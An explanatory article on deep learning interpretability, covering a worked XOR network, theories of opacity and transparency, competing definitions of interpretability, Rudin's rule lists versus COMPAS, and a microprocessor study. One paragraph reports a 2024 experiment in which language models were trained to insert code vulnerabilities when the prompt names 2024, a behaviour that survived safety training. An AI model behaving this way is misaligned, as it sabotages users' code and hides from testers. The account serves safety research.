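# Interpretability of deep learning models: what it means to explain a statistical system, and the limits of transparency

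## What is a deep learning model, and why is it hard to explain?

In machine learning, interpretability covers both the properties that make a model understandable to people and the methods for studying it. The term is used most often about deep learning models, the systems behind current chatbots, image classifiers and translation services. A deep learning model (or network) is a function with many layers of simple units, whose numerical weights are fitted to data by a training procedure. No programmer writes the rules that lead from an input to an output. The people who build a model can therefore read every number in it and still not know why it labels one photograph a dog and the next a wolf. Attempts to work out what networks learn go back to the 1980s and earlier (see the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), and researchers still disagree about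 what a successful answer would look like.

### Units, weights and layers

A unit, or neuron, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the products and one more number, the bias. A fixed function, the activation function, then turns this sum, z, into the unit's output, or activation. The usual default is max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the activations of the layer before it. The last layer gives the network's output, and the layers between input and output are called hidden layers. In the textbook section *Feedforward Neural Networks*, "deep" refers only to the number of layers.

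A network with two inputs and two hidden units is small enough to follow by hand. Each input, x1 or x2, is either 0 (off) or 1 (on):

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

output = h1 − 2·h2

The four weights leading into the hidden units are all 1. The biases are 0 for h1 and −1 for h2. The output layer has weights of 1 and −2, a bias of 0 and no activation function. That makes nine numbers in all, and they give these results:

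| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | max(0, 0) = 0 | max(0, −1) = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| 0 | 1 | max(0, 1) = 1 | max(0, 0) = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 1 | 0 | max(0, 1) = 1 | max(0, 0) = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | max(0, 2) = 2 | max(0, 1) = 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is on, and 0 otherwise. This function is called "exclusive or", or XOR. The network's method is easy to explain. h1 counts the inputs that are on, and h2 is 1 if both are on and 0 otherwise. The output is h1 minus twice h2, so when both inputs are on, it is 2 minus 2, or 0.

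*Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning* by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, uses the same network as its first example because a plain weighted sum cannot produce the right outputs. Such a sum has the form a·x1 + b·x2 + c. The output must be 0 when both inputs are off, so c must be 0. It must be 1 when only one input is on, so a and b must each be 1. But then the output is 2 when both inputs are on, and the right answer is 0. The weighted sum with the lowest average squared error outputs 0.5 in every case. The network can get every case right because it has a hidden layer with an activation function.

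### Where the weights come from

A programmer who wanted XOR would write one line that returns 1 if x1 and x2 differ and 0 otherwise. Anyone who reads the line can see why it gives the output it does. A network instead learns this behaviour through training, which requires a set of examples with the right answers (the training data) and a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers. The weights start at small random values. The most common training methods use gradient descent, which calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers it.

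Adjusting one weight of the XOR network shows how the procedure works. Suppose every number above is in place except the last weight, which is −1 instead of −2. The outputs for the four cases are then 0, 1, 1 and 1. Only the fourth is wrong, by 1, so the mean squared error is 1/4. The slope of the loss with respect to this weight is 0.5, so lowering the weight lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.5, the weight moves to −1.25 and the loss falls to about 0.14. Each further step closes a quarter of the remaining gap, and after ten steps the weight is about −1.94. Real training adjusts all the weights together by the same principle. The procedure uses the four examples and the size of the error, but not the rule "exactly one input on".

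Developers then try the trained network on test data, examples they kept out of training. If it does well, they usually put it to use. If not, they change the architecture or the training settings and start again.

### What changes with a billion weights

The two-unit network is easy to explain because it contains only a few numbers, all of them integers, and because the reader already knows what it is for. Real networks have neither advantage. Even for XOR, gradient descent would usually not find such clean integers, according to *Deep Feedforward Networks*. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Timothy Nguyen (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the number of parameters (weights and biases) in neural networks at "millions if not trillions". At one multiplication a second, a person would need almost 32 years to use each of a billion weights once.

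Size is arguably a smaller problem than not knowing what to look for. With XOR, we can describe the task and look for that description in the weights. Nobody has a comparable description of what makes a photograph a photograph of a cat, or of which word should come next in a letter. Anyone who had one could have written the program by hand. The training data don't help either, because they specify what the output layer should produce but not what the hidden layers should compute. As Barez and colleagues write, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

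In older forms of machine learning, people often chose the intermediate quantities themselves. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) gives the example of psychiatry, where a specialist might choose to measure cortical thickness in a brain scan. A deep network learns its own intermediate quantities, and the specialist may have no word for them. These quantities are also distributed, meaning that the network represents each property of the input across many units, each of which also helps represent many other properties. One proposed reason is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has units.

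A neural network is its mathematics and code, so we have complete information about it and don't have to worry, as a physicist does, that the equations may not fit the object. Timothy Nguyen therefore calls networks "structurally transparent", but adds that we still don't understand their inner workings.

Full access to a network also doesn't explain how its weights came to have their values. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, distinguish prediction opacity, ignorance of the real-world patterns that a trained network encodes, from learning opacity, a lack of understanding of how the weights evolve during training. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton had earlier described something similar as a lack of algorithmic transparency. Stein and Raidl trace learning opacity to features that training shares with complex systems in nature: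 small differences in the starting weights can grow into large ones, each update feeds into the next, and the result is sensitive to the particular training data. Removing these features would change how networks learn, so some of the opacity may be irreducible. The argument relies on an analogy, and it seems stronger for the exact path of the weights than for coarse facts about training. Timothy Nguyen points to scaling laws, which let researchers predict a network's final loss from its size, data and computing power before training begins.

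### Regularities in a sample

A trained network is a statistical system because it captures regularities in a sample. Training lowers the network's average error on a set of collected examples, and it can use any pattern that lowers the error. Ratti connects this with the statistician Leo Breiman, who in 2001 contrasted two ways of working with data. Traditional statisticians often seek a simple picture of how the inputs relate to the response. Practitioners in the "algorithmic" culture, which largely overlaps with machine learning, look for a function that predicts well, whether or not it reveals anything about the world.

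Different networks can have zero error on the same sample. Take a second network for the same four cases, with h1 = max(0, x1 − x2), h2 = max(0, x2 − x1), and output = h1 + h2. It also gives 0, 1, 1, 0, but its hidden units respond to different things from the original's. In these cases, h1 is active when only the first input is on, and h2 when only the second is. The two networks' outputs can also differ outside the training cases. With both inputs at 0.5, the original network outputs 1 and the new one outputs 0. The four examples provide no basis for choosing between them, and the solution gradient descent reaches depends partly on the random starting values.

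In larger networks this looseness produces shortcuts, which *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) defines as spurious rules that hold in the training data and fail in the real world. Timothy Nguyen cites the well-known case of image classifiers that recognised cows much more readily on grass than on a beach. Ratti mentions networks that sort medical images into cancer and non-cancer by non-medical information left in the image by mistake. Image textures and rare words can also serve as shortcuts, according to *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026), which notes that shortcuts can make accuracy unacceptably low for some group of people even when average accuracy is high. Test data will not reveal a shortcut if they contain the same spurious pattern, which can easily happen when training and test examples come from one source.

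*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) offers some theory on why this happens. It analyses a network trained on an XOR task with an extra input pattern that is simpler than XOR and correlated with the right answer but irrelevant to it. The simpler pattern competes with the XOR signal during training and eventually suppresses it. This proof covers one stylised task and does not automatically carry over to photographs or hospital records. Networks also don't always depend on spurious patterns, since a real cause of the label usually predicts the label too. But the loss counts only errors, and a spurious pattern can produce as few errors on the training data as a real cause. Looking at one part of the trained network is not enough to tell which of them it uses. In the vision networks that *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* examined,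 shortcut learning was spread through the whole network, with the early layers contributing mostly by encoding the spurious pattern and the later ones by losing the relevant one.

### Opaque to whom?

A system is opaque to someone who does not know or cannot follow how it works. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016), which deals with systems that classify and rank, such as spam filters, credit scoring and search engines, identifies three sources of opacity. A company or state may keep the system's workings secret. The person may lack the technical skill to follow them. Or the opacity may come from the nature of machine learning algorithms and the scale at which they have to operate to be useful.

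When a bank refuses an applicant a loan because of a model's score, publishing the model's weights removes the secrecy, and hiring an engineer makes up for the applicant's lack of skill. If the model were a two-unit network, the engineer could then explain the decision. With a billion weights, there are too many connections for even a competent engineer to go through the whole system, a point that *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) develops from Burrell. A disclosure rule can therefore work as intended without giving the applicant a reason for the refusal.

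The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys developed a related idea from computer simulations, in which a machine carries out far more steps than any person could check. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) defined a process as epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if X does not know, at t, every epistemically relevant element of the process. It is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all. Opacity therefore depends on both the agent and the time. The XOR network is opaque to a newcomer only until they work through the table, which takes a few minutes. A large simulation is essentially opaque to every human being, and Humphreys and others later extended the idea to deep networks.

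Which elements count as "relevant" depends on the case. Humphreys gives the example of a step in a mathematical proof that one reader needs and another finds too trivial to mention. Requiring knowledge of *every* relevant element is also strict, and he concedes that philosophers have long argued over whether the user of a scientific instrument needs to know what goes on inside it. But the requirement may also be too weak, because someone could know every element of a process and still miss what matters about it. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that follows each molecule in a glass of water. It would produce a mountain of tape, and nobody would know how to find the turbulence or the temperature in it.

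Ratti objects that opacity is a problem only for some goals. In cancer genomics, biologists cannot turn a large model into a mechanism, meaning an account of which entities act on which and in what order. They can still use the model to sort tumours into molecular classes and check those classes against clinical and laboratory measurements. The objection holds to the extent that such independent checks are possible, which they are to some extent in cancer genomics but may not be in other uses.

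### What people want explanations for

An engineer looking for faults needs to know whether a classifier responds to the cow or to the grass. A scientist may hope to learn from the model. Barez and colleagues mention chess and Go, where a network may have found solutions that its developers did not anticipate. The loan applicant wants grounds she can contest, such as a wrong figure for her income, rather than a theory of the network. Doctors and astronomers who work with a model's outputs want to know whether they are justified in relying on it. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) names doubts about reliability and limits on scientific understanding as the main worries that opacity raises.

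Safety is another reason to explain models, and it has become prominent as models act more on their own. A model that behaves well in tests may not behave well in use. In a 2024 experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the second behaviour, and a test that never mentioned 2024 would not have revealed it. Follow-up work found that a simple classifier using the model's internal activations could predict almost perfectly whether the hidden behaviour would be triggered. Detecting the behaviour did not remove it, however, and Barez and colleagues caution that the assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer is still largely untested.

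## What do researchers mean when they call a model interpretable?

Researchers use "interpretable" to refer to several different properties, and a model can have one without the others. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, tried to separate them because papers kept calling linear models interpretable and deep networks uninterpretable without defining the word. Lipton found that a linear model, which is a weighted sum of its inputs, is more interpretable than a deep network in some senses and less in others.

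### Why people want it

Standard tests of a model only compare its predictions with the right answers. People who also ask for an interpretation must want something these tests don't measure. Lipton found five such goals in the literature: trust, knowledge of causes, confidence that the model will work in new conditions, useful information, and fairness.

Some of these goals can be met without understanding how a model works. If trust means expecting accurate predictions, a good test score is enough. If it means being willing to hand over control, it matters which cases the model gets wrong, since a model that errs only where people also err can take over without any expected loss of accuracy. A diagnostic system can give a doctor useful information by showing her similar past cases, even if she learns nothing about how the system works.

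A model's predictions may become less reliable when it is used under new conditions. Lipton cites a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The records supported this, because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. But if a hospital used the model to decide who needs urgent care, it would treat them less aggressively, and the prediction would no longer hold. Here, as with the other motives for interpretability, training minimises errors on collected data, which differs from what people want.

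### Three kinds of transparency

Lipton sorts the proposed remedies into transparency and post-hoc explanation. A model is transparent, in his sense, if a person can follow how it works. Other fields use the word differently. *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (Mei, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) lists seven definitions, six of which concern disclosure, such as disclosure of how a company processes consumers' data.

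A model is *simulatable* if a person can take in the whole model at once, or at least work through every step from input to prediction in a reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure, for example whether we can prove that it will arrive at a single best solution. Post-hoc explanation leaves the model unchanged and adds a sentence, a picture, a list of similar cases, or a simpler model that imitates it near one input. Lipton points out that humans are interpretable only in this post-hoc sense, since nobody can inspect the brain process behind a decision, and the reasons people give may come from a different process.

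A short rule list makes a good test case. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, fitted this one to records from Broward County, Florida, to predict whether a person would face a new criminal charge within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
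3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

The table compares it with a linear model that has 300 inputs and with a deep network.

| | Rule list | Linear model, 300 inputs | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatable | Yes, in seconds | Barely: minutes of arithmetic, and too many weights to hold in mind | No |
| Decomposable | Yes | Only if every input has a plain meaning and every weight a stable one | Inputs often, hidden units mostly not |
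| Algorithmically transparent | Yes, with this training method | Yes, in the usual case | No |

The rule list passes the last test only because of how Angelino and colleagues trained it. Older methods build a list or tree by adding whichever condition looks best at each step, and they don't measure how far the result is from the best one. Angelino and colleagues' algorithm, CORELS, minimises a score equal to the share of training errors plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.005, it keeps a rule only if the rule cuts training error by at least half a percentage point. CORELS calculates the lowest score that any extension of an unfinished list could reach, and discards the unfinished list if a finished one already has a lower score. When it stops, it has proved that no list built from the same conditions has a lower score.

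The linear model fails tests of interpretability that people usually assume it passes. With 300 weights, it is harder to simulate than the two-unit XOR network, which has nine numbers. It often fails on decomposability too, because engineers may have to feed it elaborate combinations of the original measurements to match a deep network's accuracy, and the weight on such a combination is hard to interpret. Deep networks usually take in pixels, words or other lightly processed data, so at least their inputs make sense. The linear model has a clear advantage in training, because we know the shape of its error surface and can normally prove that training converges to a unique solution.

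### Same predictions, different weights

Even plain inputs don't guarantee that the weights have plain meanings. Suppose a lender's linear model uses an applicant's income according to a tax return (x1) and according to bank statements (x2). The two figures are nearly equal for almost everyone. Here are the scores from three sets of weights:

| x1 | x2 | weights (2, 0) | weights (1, 1) | weights (5, −3) |
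|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.00 | 1.01 | 2.00 | 2.01 | 1.97 |
| 1.50 | 1.49 | 3.00 | 2.99 | 3.03 |
| 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | −1.00 |

In the first three rows, the models give almost the same scores. Each pair of weights adds up to 2, so every score equals 2·x1 + w2·(x2 − x1), where w2 is the second weight, and the last term is close to zero when the inputs are nearly equal. But the weights suggest different roles for the bank figure: it is irrelevant under (2, 0), it matters as much as the other figure under (1, 1), and a higher value counts against the applicant under (5, −3). All three pairs fit the data about equally well, so a few different applicants in the sample could move the fitted weights from one pair to another. If x1 and x2 were exactly equal for everyone, the three pairs would fit equally well, and linear regression would no longer have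 a unique solution.

Lipton gives a similar case from medicine. The association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model's inputs also include old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

The weights accurately describe this model. If the lender uses (5, −3), an applicant whose bank figure alone goes up gets a lower score, as the last row shows. But the weights are a poor guide to how income relates to repayment, and people who call linear models interpretable often have that relationship in mind.

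### Later definitions

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human". They complained that researchers mostly relied on knowing it when they saw it, and proposed three levels of evaluation. The most demanding tests real users on the real task, such as whether doctors diagnose better with the explanation than without it. A less demanding level gives lay people a simplified task, such as predicting a model's output from an input and an explanation. The least demanding involves no people and measures a stand-in for interpretability, such as the number of rules. The validity of the stand-in depends on the earlier human experiments that support it.

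Doshi-Velez and Kim also said that an explanation is needed when the problem is incompletely specified. Machines that sort letters by postal code don't need to provide one, because mistakes have minor consequences or because long use has shown that the system works. Incompleteness is different from uncertainty that engineers can quantify, such as uncertainty about a missile's position. Fairness in a credit model is incompletely specified because nobody can list every way in which the model might turn out to be unfair.

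In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) define the term as using models to extract relevant knowledge about relationships in the data. They judge an interpretation by three standards: predictive accuracy, or how well the model fits those relationships; descriptive accuracy, or how well the interpretation captures what the model learned; and relevancy, or whether the interpretation gives a particular audience insight into its problem. They add that nobody should interpret parts of a model that change under small changes to the data. The lender's model predicts well, and reading off its weights gives perfect descriptive accuracy, but the weights are unstable, so we can't learn anything reliable from them about income and repayment.

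*What is Interpretability?*, by Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, separates interpretation from explanation. Philosophers classify explanations by what does the explaining, such as a law of nature or a mechanism, and by how it does so, for instance by deduction. In that sense, a network's output follows from its weights and operations, so a complete list of them already explains the output, but nobody can grasp this explanation. Interpreting means turning an explanation into one that is easier to understand. One explanation is "local" relative to another if it covers only part of what the other covers. For example, an account of the forces between the planets is local relative to the law of gravitation.

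In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) use "interpretability" for a grasp of a model's structure and "explainability" for the ability to connect that structure with what scientists know about the subject. Newton's law of gravitation would be just as interpretable if the gravitational constant had a different value, because its form would be the same. Explainability requires some interpretability, but a model can be interpretable without being explainable. Astronomers, for example, understand every parameter in formulas they use for the density of dark matter haloes, but still cannot say why the density follows that pattern.

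These definitions conflict. The lender's model with weights (5, −3) is interpretable by Gambhir and colleagues' definition, since anyone can see how its inputs produce its output, but Murdoch and colleagues would advise against interpreting it. Their "interpretation" is closer to what the physicists call an explanation. Computer scientists often use "explainable" for a black box that comes with a separate post-hoc account. A claim that some method makes a model interpretable therefore means little until its author picks a definition, as Lipton had asked authors to do.

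### The case for models interpretable by design

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) thinks that for important decisions we should build models people can follow from the start. She gives no single definition of interpretability because it varies by field. An interpretable model is usually one whose form the designers have restricted, for example to a few rules, or to functions in which more prior offences never lower the predicted risk. A black box is a model that is either too complicated for any human to understand or a trade secret.

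Her best-known example compares the rule list above with COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts have used in bail and parole decisions. COMPAS uses answers to more than 130 questions, some of them about the defendant's parents and finances. It rates people from 1 to 10, and Angelino and colleagues counted 5 or more as a prediction of a new charge. They divided 6,907 complete records into ten parts, trained rule lists on nine and tested on the tenth, repeating this until each part had been used for testing. The rule lists were right in 66.5% of test cases on average (standard deviation 1.8 points) and COMPAS in 66.0% (1.9 points).

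The two also made similar errors across racial groups, wrongly predicting a new charge more often for Black than for white defendants. The rule list shows how this might happen without race as an input. It uses age and prior offences, and Black defendants in the data were younger and had more recorded crimes on average (4.4 against 2.6). Simpler models also leave less room for data-entry mistakes. Rudin calculates that if clerks get 1% of entries wrong, more than half of all COMPAS questionnaires will contain a mistake.

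This result is limited evidence that simple models can match complicated ones. About 46% of the people in the records faced a new charge, so a model that always predicted "no" would be right 54% of the time. Neither system predicts very well, and it may be easier for a simple model to match a complicated one when little of the outcome can be predicted. COMPAS is also an odd choice for an argument about machine learning, because experts designed it by hand, and Rudin says that it would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison shows that secrecy and 130 questions did not make COMPAS more accurate. The same experiment also tested complicated learned models. Random forests (which combine many decision trees) and seven other algorithms did not significantly outperform the rule lists, though none of them was a neural network. The experiment measured accuracy and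 counted rules, which is the least demanding of Doshi-Velez and Kim's levels of evaluation, and did not test whether judges decide better with a rule list.

### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

Rudin disputes the common assumption that interpretable models must be less accurate. She reproduces a chart from a 2016 research programme of DARPA, the American defence research agency, that shows accuracy falling smoothly as explainability rises. The chart is not based on data, and its axes have no units. In her experience, algorithms differ little in accuracy on structured data, meaning tables whose columns are already meaningful. The organisers of a 2018 contest on credit scoring told entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but an interpretable model performed as well as the black boxes and won a prize.

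Interpretability can improve accuracy over the course of a project. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from records that went back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms performed within 1% of one another. The larger gains came when the team could read a model, notice a problem in the data, and fix it.

Murdoch and colleagues describe a trade-off, as do Gambhir and colleagues, who put it in terms of expressivity. Model A is more expressive than model B if it can approximate every function that B can. A designer who restricts a model to simple forms makes it less expressive, so its best possible fit to the training data may get worse but cannot improve. If the real pattern is simple, the designer loses nothing. Rudin denies only that a loss is *necessary*, so the two positions are compatible. The researchers disagree about how often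 real problems have simple solutions.

Rudin argues that a simple model can often be about as accurate as the best model. The argument concerns the Rashomon set, which contains all the models whose error is within some small margin of the lowest achievable error. It is named after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Limited data often can't separate these models, so the set may be large. The two XOR networks in the previous section and the lender's three pairs of weights are small examples. A large, varied set probably includes some functions that a simple model can approximate well, and then a simple model is accurate too. Rudin presents this as a conjecture. It fits the observation that very different algorithms often reach about the same accuracy, but a large set could also consist entirely of complicated models.

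The same fact makes the chosen model's reasons less impressive. With a slightly different choice of age brackets, CORELS produced one form of list in about seven of ten training runs and a longer form in the rest. For a 24-year-old with two prior offences, the first form gives "no" and the second gives "yes". Each list is provably the best for the nine tenths of the records it was trained on. The court could tell this defendant exactly which rule applied to him, but that would not explain why it used a list containing that rule. Rudin sees such variety as an advantage because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them, but the advantage to the defendant is less obvious.

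### Beyond tables

A rule list about individual pixels would be useless, so Rudin proposes a different kind of restriction for images. People often justify identifying a bird by comparing its parts with those of birds they know, and she and her colleagues built networks that do something similar. A layer at the end stores parts of training images as prototypes, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow. The network measures how closely parts of a new image resemble each prototype, and a weighted sum of these similarities determines the species it predicts. By 2018 such networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were based on. The comparisons are part of the computation rather than an explanation added afterwards. But the similarities are still calculated by the layers of a deep network, so a person can see that it matched two heads without knowing why it scored them as similar.

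The case is weaker still for language. Gambhir and colleagues argue that very expressive networks suit language because its structure is unknown and highly complex. They class deep networks as barely interpretable, and commercial language models as not interpretable at all for users who have no access to the function. Their ranking is no better supported by measurement than DARPA's chart, and they warn that it is subjective. Still, nobody has a rule list that can translate a letter. Rudin's position has some support in physics, where researchers often distil an opaque classifier into a fast, interpretable one for the system that selects collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. Gambhir and colleagues recommend the most interpretable model that is just expressive enough for the job, and for some jobs that is a deep network.

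Rudin's policy proposal leaves room for this. She would forbid a black box in certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a later review by Rudin and colleagues, restates the proposal so that the deployer must prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. They expect that black boxes would then rarely, if ever, make such decisions. That seems plausible for bail and credit, where the data come in tables. For systems that read free text, the 2021 version could rule out useful models because it is hard to prove that no interpretable alternative exists.

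### Is the concept worth keeping?

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that "interpretability" and related words have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that this makes them poorly suited to the problems that led people to use them. People want to prevent dangerous failures and discrimination, and interpretability is at most one way to do that. They can test a system for failures, or compare its error rates across groups, without knowing how it works. The COMPAS case gives her some support, because journalists at ProPublica found the racial difference in its errors without access to the model.

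Vagueness alone isn't a good reason to drop the word "interpretable", because researchers can give it a more exact meaning. For example, they can ask whether a person can work through a rule list by hand, which has a clear answer. The claim about other means is more serious. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, a paper on medical machine learning, Grote offers the basis of a reply by asking which purposes opacity obstructs. Grote names two: making sure that a model generalises to new settings, and helping clinicians and machines make good decisions together.

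The pneumonia model shows how opacity can obstruct the first. Like the shortcuts in the previous section, the danger would not have shown up in test data from the same hospitals. Someone who saw that the model treated asthma as protective could have spotted it. A carefully designed trial might have caught it too, but only if someone had thought to look at asthma patients. Comparing error rates likewise requires knowing which groups to compare. Krishnan is right that when people know what could go wrong, they can often test for it directly, and proven reliability may then be enough. A readable model is most useful for finding problems that nobody thought to test for.

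## Does seeing how a model works explain what it does?

Transparency is the availability of information about how a system works. An explanation answers a why-question or a how-question about something in particular, such as one wrong label. People often expect transparency to provide explanations. Ananny and Crawford (2016) observe in *Seeing without knowing* that people sometimes equate seeing a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it. Expecting an explanation is reasonable for the two-unit XOR network, because anyone who reads its nine numbers can soon say why it gives the output it does. But people can have complete information about a system and still fail to explain its behaviour, and they can explain some behaviour with hardly any information about the system's internals.

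### Complete access to a microchip

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested the standard methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers already understand. They chose the MOS 6502, an early processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. Another team had removed the chip's casing with acid, photographed the chip, and worked out how its 3,510 transistors (tiny switches) are connected. A simulation based on their wiring diagram ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall for ten seconds each. It recorded the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

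They also knew what a good explanation would look like, since computer science students learn it. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out, such as the unit that adds two stored numbers. That unit is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

Neuroscientists often look at what an animal can no longer do after losing part of its brain. Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn by fixing it in the "on" position, and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game. They found 1,560 transistors that all three games needed, 200 that two games needed, and 186 that only one needed. The 186 belong to simple components such as adders, which have nothing to do with any particular game, so it would be a mistake to call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors". Brown (2014),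 in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, had imagined a similar study, in which a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and maps which parts are necessary for which functions. Brown asked whether she would then understand how a computer works.

The other methods also found real structure in the chip's activity, but not the structure that explains it:

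| Method | What it found | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | Several apparent types | The chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups don't reveal how it computes |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors with a strong relationship | None of the five examples shown was directly related to brightness |
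| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms much like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether one region's past activity helps predict another's | Some real influences, such as that of the registers (which store numbers) on the accumulator (which stores results) | The accumulator's influence on the registers, in Pitfall |
| Summarise all the activity with six components | Components that match the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | How the chip processes information |

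Jonas and Kording could simulate a microprocessor perfectly from its wiring diagram, so they could predict what it would do next, but the neuroscience methods they applied to it did not explain why it behaved that way.

The study does not show that complete data can never lead to an explanation. Jonas and Kording call their use of the methods naïve, and they studied the chip only while it started up three games. They point out that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation, and that anyone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for them. The recordings did not supply the concept of an adder. People who study deep networks have an advantage over most neuroscientists because they can choose any input and alter any unit. But they have no engineer's description to check their results against, and a trained network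 may not divide into parts as neatly as a designed chip.

### Explanations from outside

People explain each other's behaviour every day without looking at anyone's brain. If Maria left a meeting early, "she had a train to catch" is a good explanation, provided it is true. It implies that she would have stayed longer if the train had left later, which would not be obvious from a recording of all her neurons. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, notes that we can explain human behaviour by neurobiological mechanisms, computational processes, or beliefs and desires, and considers all three legitimate. The explanation could still be wrong, since Maria may have been bored and used the train as an excuse. We might find out by watching what she does when she has no train to catch.

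Suppose a bank uses a model to refuse a loan to an applicant who earns €30,000, and tells her that it would have granted the loan if she had earned €35,000. A clerk can check this by running the model again with the higher income and everything else unchanged. The clerk needs permission to run the model but doesn't need to see its weights. Researchers have turned such statements into a method called counterfactual explanation. The statement partly explains why the bank refused her, but not why the model treats €30,000 as too little.

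Some philosophers would not accept this as an explanation. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, argues that on some leading accounts, the inputs and outputs of a black box are not enough to explain anything. One of her examples is a 1978 model of American presidential elections by the economist Ray Fair, which suggests that the party in power wins again if the economy is strong. The correlation is fairly robust, but political scientists wanted to know what process produces it. The loan statement is better supported than Fair's correlation because the clerk changed only the income, whereas nobody can repeat an election with a different economy. But neither describes the steps between input and output.

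### Creel's three kinds of transparency

Creel distinguishes three things a skilled user might know about a program. *Functional* transparency is knowing the algorithm the program follows. *Structural* transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm. *Run* transparency is knowing what happened on one occasion, including the hardware and the input data. Creel argues that each can occur without the others.

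Large climate models often lack functional transparency. Programmers add local fixes that make the model work but have no basis in theory, and these can change the algorithm in unintended ways. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey lacked structural transparency. They knew which algorithm two standard software packages were supposed to follow, but not how the code actually behaved. When they calculated the same quantity with both packages and compared the results, they discovered coding errors that their field had not known about. Run transparency matters for telescopes carried by balloons, where cosmic rays can flip bits in the computer's memory and cause errors that don't show up in the algorithm or the code.

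Anyone who has a deep network's weights can in principle trace how each unit responds to a new image. Creel says that in this sense we can know how the code carries out the algorithm. But we still don't know why the network classified the image correctly or how much each unit contributed, so we lack functional transparency. Humphreys had suggested that slowing a computation down enough for a person to examine every step would make it transparent. Creel replies that this could take longer than a lifetime, and that even a person who finished might not see how the steps work together. Following one input through the model isn't enough either, because a program may have a few simple paths and many that nobody can follow.

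These distinctions matter for disclosure because a company can publish its weights, its code and the records of a particular run, but it can't publish the algorithm its network has learned unless someone has worked out what it is. Knowing that algorithm, which Creel calls functional transparency, is already close to having an explanation.

### Different people, different questions

Zednik begins with the people who deal with a system and what they need to know. He adapts a scheme that David Marr proposed in 1982 for explaining vision and other kinds of information processing. At the computational level, we ask what the system does and why. At the algorithmic level, we ask how it does it, and at the implementational level, where in the physical machine this happens. In Zednik's main example, a bank uses a learned model to estimate the risk of a loan:

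| Question | Who mainly asks it | Example of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| What does the model do? | The clerk who enters the data | It turns an income, a date of birth and an address into a risk score |
| Why does it do that? | The loan officer, the applicant, the regulator | It has picked up a link between low income and missed payments |
| How does it do it? | The software engineer | It sorts applicants into categories it has learned, then combines these |
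| Where does it do it? | The hardware engineer | It runs on a particular set of chips |

Others may ask the last question too, for example an applicant who wants to know which country's laws apply to her data.

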